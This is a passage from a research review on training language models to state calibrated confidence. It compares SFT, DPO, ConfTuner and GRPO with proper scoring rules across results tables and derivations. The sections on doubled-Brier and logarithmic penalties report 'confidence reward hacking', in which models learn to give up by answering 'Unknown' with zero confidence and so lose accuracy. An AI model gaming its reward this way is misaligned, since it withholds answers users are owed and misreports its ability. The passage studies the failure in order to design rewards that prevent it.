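The same explanation should apply to DPO, but it doesn't predict DPO's results. Zhang and colleagues' pairs set the correct score against a random wrong one. Consider a text of one sentence, from a pool in which a fraction $p_k$ of the sentences have the correct score $k$. Each of the other ten scores is equally likely to be the rejected one. Score $k$ therefore beats score $j$ in proportion to $p_k$ and loses to it in proportion to $p_j$. DPO's loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for $k$ over $j$ is $p_k/(p_k + p_j)$, which gives

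$$s_k \propto r_k\,p_k^{1/b}$$

where $s_k$ is the trained model's probability of writing $k$, $r_k$ is the reference model's probability and $b$ is the weight on staying near the reference.

Zhang and colleagues' reference model had already been through SFT. If SFT had worked perfectly, $r_k$ would equal $p_k$ and the trained model would have $s_k \propto p_k^{1+1/b}$. Raising the probabilities to this power makes them more extreme without changing which is largest. In the earlier pool with 70% correct answers, 10 would still be the most likely score, and at $b = 0.1$ it would be about 11,000 times as likely as 0. A fully trained DPO model should therefore write the same numbers as a fully trained SFT model.

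When SFT and DPO both used the smaller model's labels, their calibration was similar, but DPO ranked the sentences better. With GPT-4o's labels, DPO's calibration error was a third of SFT's. The difference between the most likely score and the average score can't explain either advantage.

A possible explanation, inferred from how the training data was built, is that DPO focused more of its learning on the scores. The paragraphs averaged about 130 words and six sentences, so the scores made up less than 5% of the tokens. SFT trains the model to give every token a higher probability, including the words of the paragraph. The model wrote those words itself and they don't show how to score them, but they still affect each update.

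DPO depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected outputs. Both contain the same sentences, so the first sentence cancels exactly. Later sentences follow different scores in the two outputs, but their probabilities should be similar enough to mostly cancel too. Nearly all of the difference then comes from the scores. If SFT stopped well short of its optimum because so little of its training signal concerned the scores, DPO could do better even though both methods have the same ideal result.

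DPO pairs don't always have this advantage. In *LACIE*, an early use of DPO for confidence, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) paired entirely different responses to the same question. They sampled ten responses from Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions and asked a second model, acting as a listener, whether to accept each response. The listener was supposed to judge only how confident the response sounded, so they removed the answer itself from the text it saw.

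Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the highest rank, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted. DPO then trained the model on about 14,000 pairs ranked this way. The model learned to sound confident when it was right, through its tone, the details it included and any number it stated.

Across three models, the listener's AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points and its calibration error fell by 7.8 points. When people read answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. This shows that preference pairs can make a model's expressed confidence more useful to people. But the pairs in *LACIE* differ in their answers, style and confidence, so they don't isolate confidence as Zhang and colleagues' pairs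 do.

A later experiment is some evidence against the idea that SFT performs worse because its loss covers every word. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several methods, including an SFT method and Zhang and colleagues' DPO method.

| | SFT, ECE | DPO, ECE | SFT, rank correlation | DPO, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.195 | 0.261 |
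| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.143 | 0.220 | 0.500 | 0.352 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.177 | 0.118 | 0.241 | 0.015 |

DPO was better calibrated than SFT only on the trivia questions, where the model gave short answers. This suggests that long text isn't SFT's main problem. If it were, DPO's advantage should have been largest on the multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning.

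Shi and colleagues also tried applying the loss only to the words that express uncertainty. This gave the best calibration of any method they tested when the target was their own measure of how much 20 sampled answers disagreed. When the target was semantic entropy, an older measure of disagreement, the same restricted loss did worse than ordinary SFT on all three question sets, with an ECE of 0.316 on MMLU-Pro. Restricting the loss therefore isn't enough if the target is poor. These results are indirect evidence about self-assessment, though, because the evaluation partly measures agreement with the sampled answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

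### A different loss for SFT

If SFT writes bad numbers because it learns the frequency of each label, a different loss should fix this without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, tested such a loss. Their method, also called ConfTuner, has the model answer a question and then looks at the probability $s_k$ it gives to each possible score $k$ from 0 to $N$. The loss is

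$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{N} s_k\left(y - \frac{k}{N}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Each score is penalised by its squared distance from the outcome, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. The researchers prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score nearest to its true chance of being correct. For a chance of 0.667, on a scale from 0 to 100, this is 67.

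For a given answer, ConfTuner's loss is exactly the negative of the expected reward in GRPO with a quadratic reward function. GRPO estimates that expectation by sampling confidence scores, while ConfTuner calculates it from the probabilities of every possible score. The advantage of reward-based methods for confidence stated as a number therefore need not come from reinforcement learning itself.

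Li, Wu and colleagues trained ConfTuner on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, with one response per question. They compared it with *LACIE*'s method and with SaySelf, which sets its confidence targets from how well repeated answers agree. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets, with ECE first and AUROC second in each cell.

| Model | Start | LACIE | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
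|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 / 0.592 | 0.239 / 0.623 | 0.249 / 0.592 | 0.108 / 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 / 0.616 | 0.340 / 0.646 | 0.341 / 0.619 | 0.287 / 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 / 0.522 | 0.368 / 0.580 | 0.406 / 0.574 | 0.188 / 0.681 |

ConfTuner had the best averages for every model. Its training also helped when the Llama model rated its confidence as high, medium or low instead of giving a number, raising the average AUROC from 0.572 to 0.651.

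The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from the loss, because the other methods also used different data and targets. A loss with a good optimum can still produce a poorly calibrated model. The Qwen model had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA, the type of question it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They replaced SFT's usual loss with a regression loss, which penalises the distance between the predicted and correct scores. Calibration error rose from 15.2% to 19.8%, and rank correlation fell from 51.1% to 47.1%. This is evidence against blaming SFT's problems entirely on the usual loss, but the details of a regression loss matter. One version penalises the squared distance between the *average* score and the outcome:

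$$\left(y - \sum_{k=0}^{N} s_k\frac{k}{N}\right)^2$$

In a pool with 70% correct answers, a regression loss on the model's average score is lowest whenever that average is 0.7, or 7 out of 10. A model that puts 70% of its probability on 10 and 30% on 0 already minimises this loss, but would still write 10. ConfTuner's loss doesn't have this problem because it penalises each score separately. If Zhang and colleagues used the averaged version, their regression loss would not have corrected the number the model wrote.

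### Averaged labels for SFT

The other way to fix SFT is to change the labels. If the trainer labels all ten answers in the 70% pool with a 7, the model's most likely score is also the right one. Lin and colleagues did this in 2022, using GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question as the target. Such labels are hard to get for individual answers, since each answer is either right or wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues compared SFT on averaged labels with GRPO on single labels, in a task where averages are easy to obtain. Their models read two responses to a prompt and stated the probability that people would prefer the second. The models were judging other models' outputs rather than their own. The correct probability was the share of voters who preferred the second response, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes while playing randomly chosen characters.

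SFT and GRPO each used 50,000 votes. SFT used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and trained the model to write the average of the ten. GRPO used 50,000 prompts with one vote each and a reward based on either the Brier score or the logarithm of the stated probability.

| | SFT | SFT with reasoning | GRPO, Brier reward | GRPO, logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, ECE | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.114 |
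| Gemma-2-9B, Brier score | 0.126 | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECE | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Brier score | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.110 | 0.147 |

GRPO with the Brier reward was best, but its ECE was only about 0.01 lower than that of the better SFT model in each case, as one would expect if averaging labels removes most of SFT's disadvantage. The rest of GRPO's lead may come from its data. Li, Li and colleagues credit its set of prompts, which was ten times larger and seems to have helped more than the less noisy labels used for SFT. GRPO can learn a probability from single votes, which is a practical advantage for a developer with a fixed budget for labels.

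The GRPO models' probabilities were also more consistent. The probabilities a model states before and after the order of the two responses is swapped should add up to 1. For the Gemma model trained with the Brier reward, the sum was off by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for SFT without reasoning.

The logarithmic reward gave a higher ECE than either form of SFT for both models. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made their training unstable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the logarithmic reward had the lowest calibration error of the three rewards they tried, at 2.5%, compared with 8.7% for a quadratic reward. In theory, both rewards encourage the model to state its confidence honestly, so which works better seems to depend on the task and the details of training.

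## Rewards that make honest confidence the best choice

The quadratic and logarithmic rewards encourage honesty because both are strictly proper scoring rules. Suppose a model states confidence $c$ in an answer that has a chance $p$ of being correct. It earns $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

$$E(c) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever $p$ is, stating $c = p$ earns at least as much as stating any other number. It is strictly proper if stating $p$ always earns more.

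The rewards that developers normally use with GRPO are not strictly proper. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 regardless of the stated confidence, then $E(c) = p$ for every $c$, and a model that always claims to be certain scores as well as an honest one. A linear reward, which subtracts the gap between confidence and outcome, is worse. Its expected value, $(2p-1)c - p$, is a straight line in $c$, so the best confidence is 0 or 1, as with the binary reward for verdicts. The claim that GRPO makes models overconfident is based largely on training with rewards like these. With a strictly proper reward, GRPO can produce well-calibrated confidence.

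### Paying for accuracy and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained answers and confidence together with a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer earns 1, and the Brier penalty comes off every answer:

$$f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -c^2$$

Guo and colleagues' reward is the same formula multiplied out. The expected reward is

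$$E(c) = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $p$, because any other confidence $c$ lowers it by $(c-p)^2$. An honest model's average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 70% chance of being right, it averages 0.49 by stating 0.7 and 0.40 by claiming certainty. If it chose an answer with a 30% chance of being right and stated 0.3, it would average only 0.09.

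However, the same gain in accuracy adds less to the expected reward on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03. With a plain reward for correctness, both increases would add 0.1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs to read. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. A second copy was rewarded only for correct answers and gave a confidence only when tested. They trained a third copy as a classifier to predict whether the second copy's answers were right. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems.

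| | Start | Correctness reward | Correctness reward plus classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA:** accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| **Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training:** accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
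| **Mathematics, after mathematics training:** accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The starting model was already overconfident. Its ECE was 0.53 and its accuracy was 39.7%, so its average confidence was probably about 93%. Training with the correctness reward raised its confidence to nearly 100%, and ECE fell on HotpotQA only because the model got more questions right. On the six other datasets, accuracy barely moved and ECE got worse. RLCR used the same algorithm and had almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.03. The RLCR model also wrote an analysis before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to do the same, its ECE fell only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

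The classifier is a useful comparison because it minimises the same logarithmic loss as SFT on verdicts. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked mathematics answers much better than RLCR did. But RLCR ranked answers better on unfamiliar datasets, and it needs one model instead of two.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The weight on the Brier penalty matters. If the penalty counts double, a right answer earns $1-2(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-2c^2$. The best confidence is still $p$, but an honest model now earns

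$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model can always earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, so it does better to give up on any question it would get right less than half the time. With a weight of $k$ on the penalty, giving up beats an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$, which cannot happen if $k$ is at most 1.

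A logarithmic penalty has the same problem. If a right answer earns $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-c)$, giving up is better whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. The table shows the most a model can expect to earn from an honest attempt, compared with 0 for giving up.

| Chance of being right, $p$ | Brier penalty | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
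| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues call this failure confidence reward hacking and give a simple test for it. For a proper reward, the best expected reward changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Changes in the stated confidence don't contribute to this slope, because the model is already stating the best one. Higher accuracy therefore never lowers the best expected reward if a right answer always gets at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. For a proper reward, this only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence. The ordinary Brier penalty passes because both answers get 0 when $c = 0$. With the doubled penalty, the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one gets 0, so the reward fails the test.

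Damani and colleagues had already produced the failure in an artificial task. Their model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. But when they used the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, the model got 59.5% of questions right and showed no sign of the failure.

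Tan and colleagues found the failure on ordinary datasets in July 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepMath and BigMath, and on a version of HotpotQA in which they removed two sources at random from each question. The small logarithmic penalty in the table has a weight of 0.19.

| Accuracy after training | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
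|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| With small logarithmic penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| Brier penalty, nothing for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

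The HotpotQA results follow the theory closely. With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. With the logarithmic penalty, which has a higher threshold for giving up, it lost even more at every difficulty level. The small logarithmic penalty, which makes giving up worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.5%, did no harm.

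The mathematics results fit less well. The doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but hardly changed it on BigMath, even though the model gets only a third of the hard BigMath problems right. Giving up doesn't lower accuracy if the model does it only on problems it would have got wrong anyway, which may explain the BigMath result, but Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. They also found exceptions with other models. Qwen3-4B gave up on many HotpotQA questions but not on DeepMath, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B gave up under the doubled Brier penalty but not the logarithmic one.

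The failure is easy to miss because it looks like modesty. The models mostly gave up by answering "Unknown" or something similar with zero confidence. On hard HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 6% of the time after training on correctness alone, 25% with the ordinary Brier penalty, and 53% with the doubled penalty. The reward with the ordinary penalty never makes giving up the better choice, but at $p = 0.05$ an honest attempt earns only 0.0025 more, so training does little to discourage giving up.

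### Same best confidence, different mistakes

Many rewards pass the test, and Tan and colleagues arranged several in order from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence. All but the first are strictly proper, so the same confidence is best under each of them. They differ in how much reward the model loses when it states a different confidence. The last two columns apply the formulas to a model that is right 70% of the time.

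| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | $\frac{5\ln(1+4c)-4c}{4.05}$ | $\frac{\ln(1+4c)-4c}{4.05}$ | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier penalty | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | $\frac{4c+\ln(1-0.8c)}{2.39}$ | $\frac{4c+5\ln(1-0.8c)}{2.39}$ | 0.081 | 0.049 |
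| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The 4 in two of the names is an adjustable setting, and a larger number moves each of those rewards further towards its end of the list.

Models trained on correctness alone were generally the most overconfident, while those trained with the Brier penalty or the Brier-log hybrid were well calibrated on BigMath. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often broke the required output format.

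Rewards further down the list can lower accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 53.1% right after training on correctness alone, 51.1% with the Brier penalty and 33.1% with the hybrid. None of these rewards makes a wrong answer the better choice, but Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for confident mistakes steer the model towards answers it doubts. Such answers are right less often, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

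### Training only the confidence

Giving up can increase the model's reward only if training can change the answer. If the answer is already fixed, so is $p$, and the model can influence its reward only through $c$. The reward for correctness then doesn't affect what the model learns, and the best confidence is the same for any weight on the Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues tested both versions by taking the model they had trained on correctness and continuing with the Brier penalty alone. When training covered the whole output, the model switched to empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0. When training covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08. However, AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but not which answers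 were right.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with fixed answers. The model first answered a TriviaQA question, then stated a confidence from 0 to 10, and only the confidence counted in training. The reward was $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1 and kept away from both ends to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with a second network's prediction, while GRPO compares it with the group's average.

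In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. When Tan and colleagues used nearly the same reward to train answers as well as confidence, accuracy fell to almost zero. This difference is strong evidence that the danger comes from training answers and confidence together with too little reward for correctness.

Supervised training was again competitive. A small network trained on the Llama model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also list an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.72 for LACIE, the DPO method. They copied those figures from the LACIE paper, so this isn't a controlled comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning.

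### From risk thresholds to the Brier reward

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) derives the same Brier reward differently. It starts with a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. With $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer scores $-4$, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

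They first put a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and trained with GRPO. The reward was sound, but the model learned to decline about equally often at every threshold, and it declined too often even at $t = 0$.

They then had the model state a confidence $c$ and treated it as answering whenever $t$ was no higher than $c$. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

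$$c + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-c + (c - c^2) = -c^2$. This is exactly the RLCR reward. It therefore has a practical meaning: a model that maximises it does best on average for users whose tolerance for error is unknown. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic reward instead. In this version right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest confidence, so it passes Tan and colleagues' test.

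Wu and colleagues used the same release of Qwen3-4B-Instruct as Xie and colleagues. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They used PPO for every reward except the logarithmic one, for which they used GRPO because it was more stable. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE.

| | Start | Binary reward | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
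|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.1% | 36.1% | 39.5% | 36.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| AUROC | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.902 | 0.854 |

Adding accuracy to calibration error suggests that the model's average confidence was about 92% both before and after training with the binary reward. The overconfidence already existed before this training, and the binary reward did not penalize it.

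PPO's second network gave even better confidence estimates. It is trained to predict the reward by minimising squared error, so with a binary reward it is in effect trained on the Brier score. Its predictions had a calibration error of 0.061, but they come from a separate network rather than from the text the model writes.

The skill transferred only partly to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model trained with the Brier reward got 5.8% of them right. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, which is still very high. Wu and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar calibration error (0.451), but Gemini got 54.5% of the questions right, so the two errors aren't directly comparable.

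### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO itself can also cause overconfidence. With binary verdicts, dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation changes how fast the model trains but not what it converges to. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with a strictly proper reward, the division can also change what the model converges to.

One study used questions with random outcomes. The model states the probability that an event will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. All the outputs in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the outputs in a large group state 0.65 while the other half state 0.75. The table shows how much more reward an output gets for stating 0.75 than for stating 0.65.

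| | Chance | Advantage of 0.75 over 0.65 | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.7 | +0.143 | +2 |
| It does not happen | 0.3 | −0.336 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.001 | +0.8 |

Before the division, the rare but larger loss cancels the frequent small gain, as a proper reward requires. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so only their frequency matters and training favors the higher number. When stated probabilities are close together, the average push is proportional to $2p-1$, as it was for binary verdicts, so training moves them to the most extreme number available. The same calculation applies to the Brier reward. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in its estimated updates but didn't train a model with it.

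In the first experiment, a minimal model chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each of 20 categories of question. GRPO trained it to choose 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for the rest. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a group of other genes in human cells, and its predictions were scored against laboratory results. The table compares GRPO with PPO and with RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

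| | Artificial data, ECE | Artificial data, AUROC | Gene data, ECE | Gene data, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Removing one step from GRPO eliminated nearly all the miscalibration. Accuracy, counting any probability above one half as a yes, was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem. The gene result shows the bias near its worst, because Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO late in training to see where it would settle, after its validation score had started to fall.

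They did not test self-assessment, but the bias should apply when a model rates a fixed answer several times. Whether that answer is right is effectively random to a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The bias should be weaker when each output in the group contains its own answer, because right and wrong answers then share one standard deviation. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues avoided the bias by not dividing by the standard deviation.

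### When training misses the optimum

A strictly proper reward determines which confidence is best, but training may not find it. Wu and colleagues' failed threshold prompts are one example. Results also vary widely between models trained with the same reward. *Rewarding Doubt* reduced ECE on TriviaQA to 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 0.092 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.130 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.148 in Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B also had the highest AUROC of the four, at 0.907, so it had learned to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct, even though its confidence values were inaccurate. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.34 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than for Qwen2.5-7B.

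Calibration is even harder on new tasks. After training on TriviaQA, the first Llama model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions but did not improve on CommonsenseQA, where it went from 0.282 to 0.293.

In some of Tan and colleagues' runs on HotpotQA, average confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept rising. One of these runs used the Brier penalty. In one output, the model identified the right television company, explained that a source directly supported the answer, and then gave a confidence of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. It had probably treated the scale as running from 0 to 10. When an answer has a 95% chance of being right, stating 0.1 earns 0.18 on average, while an honest 0.95 earns 0.90, but a model that almost never states high confidence has few chances to learn this from the reward. Tan and colleagues left these runs out of their main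 results and repeated them from the same starting model, and the problem mostly did not return.

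## When the model reasons before it answers or judges

The rewards in the last section encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. Most reinforcement learning rewards only the answer. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, so any change in its confidence is a side effect.

### Training for correct answers alone

Yaldiz and colleagues measured this side effect in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on CommonsenseQA and, separately, on OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages to label safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on two datasets not used in training, the science questions in OpenBookQA and XSTest, another set of prompts to label. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer letter or label at the end of its output. The table shows accuracy and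 then ECE for the smallest model, both in percent.

| | Start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |

GRPO raised accuracy more than SFT did on all four datasets, but SFT resulted in a much lower ECE. GRPO also lowered ECE, but only because the model got more questions right. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. Adding accuracy to ECE suggests that the model's average confidence was about 97% before GRPO and 98% after, compared with about 76% after SFT.

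The larger models behaved similarly. The one exception in accuracy was on XSTest, where the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better after SFT than after GRPO. On OpenBookQA, the same model's ECE was 4.9% after GRPO and 4.3% after SFT. These values are close mostly because the GRPO model's accuracy was 94%.

### The final letter as an extraction step

Yaldiz and colleagues then ran two tests on the starting models to find out where the overconfidence comes from. In the first, they sampled 64 outputs for each question, each with its own reasoning, and recorded the probability of the final letter or label. That probability was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of outputs, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the answer was right.

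The second test replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question in the same dataset, chosen because it led to a different answer. The model switched to that answer in 92.2% to 100% of cases, and its confidence in the new answer was again close to 1.

They conclude that the reasoning settles the choice, and that the model then extracts the final letter from it without evaluating the answer again. A probability near 1 therefore means that the reasoning clearly points to B, not that B is likely to be right.

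The probability that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ depends on all the reasoning $r$ it might write first:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Yaldiz and colleagues measured the last factor for one piece of reasoning at a time. If that factor is always close to 0 or 1, nearly all the model's uncertainty comes from which reasoning it writes. For example, a model that reaches B in seven attempts out of ten and C in the other three gives B an overall probability of about 0.7, even though in every attempt it gives its final letter a probability above 0.99.

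The same effect appears without any training. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Without reasoning, the probabilities of the answer's tokens were often the best way to rank right answers above wrong ones. Reasoning usually improved accuracy but made this ranking worse. In one example, the model gave a length as 3 inches instead of 2, both with and without reasoning. Its confidence rose as the reasoning approached the wrong answer and ended up higher than without reasoning.

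Long outputs don't explain the effect, because longer reasoning came with lower confidence on average. Welch and colleagues also compared a standard model with a version trained to reason, and the ranking worsened even more in that comparison. The share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one remained reliable, as we would expect from the formula above. Verdict probability gave mixed results.

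These findings complicate the comparison between SFT and GRPO in Yaldiz and colleagues' study, because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Some of SFT's lead in ECE probably comes from where the researchers read the confidence. The study did not include a model trained by SFT to reason before answering, which would have separated this effect from that of the training method.

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that GRPO can't repair the calibration because the starting model almost never produces a moderately confident output for GRPO to reinforce. But even if the model did, a binary reward wouldn't favour that output for its moderate confidence, because the reward depends only on the letter, not its probability. As they note in an appendix, GRPO would push even a calibrated letter towards certainty.

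GRPO can affect the rest of the output in the same way. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit or blame, however much it contributed to the result. The paper tracked average token probability during training and found that it rose towards 1 in both right and wrong outputs. Before training, the model's confidence in its wrong answers had varied widely.

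### A separate loss for the final letter

To correct the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues still trained the reasoning with GRPO but trained the final letter with a separate loss, the logarithmic loss used in SFT. The target is a probability of 1 on the chosen letter if the answer was right, and an equal probability on every option if it was wrong. They avoided pushing a wrong letter's probability below that equal share, because the model might then reason its way to B but write C.

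The best probability under this loss is easy to work out. Suppose there are $K$ options and the model can't tell apart a pool of outputs in which a fraction $p$ of the answers are right. The loss is lowest when the probability of the chosen letter equals its average target:

$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

For answers that are right 70% of the time, this gives 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two. The corrected loss therefore leaves some overconfidence even when training succeeds completely. Averaged over all questions, the excess is the error rate divided by $K$. The table compares this figure with the measured results, averaged over the three model sizes. Each cell lists accuracy and then ECE, in percent.

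| | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with corrected loss | ECE predicted for corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 | 78.4 / 13.1 | 4.3 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 | 92.5 / 3.0 | 1.9 |
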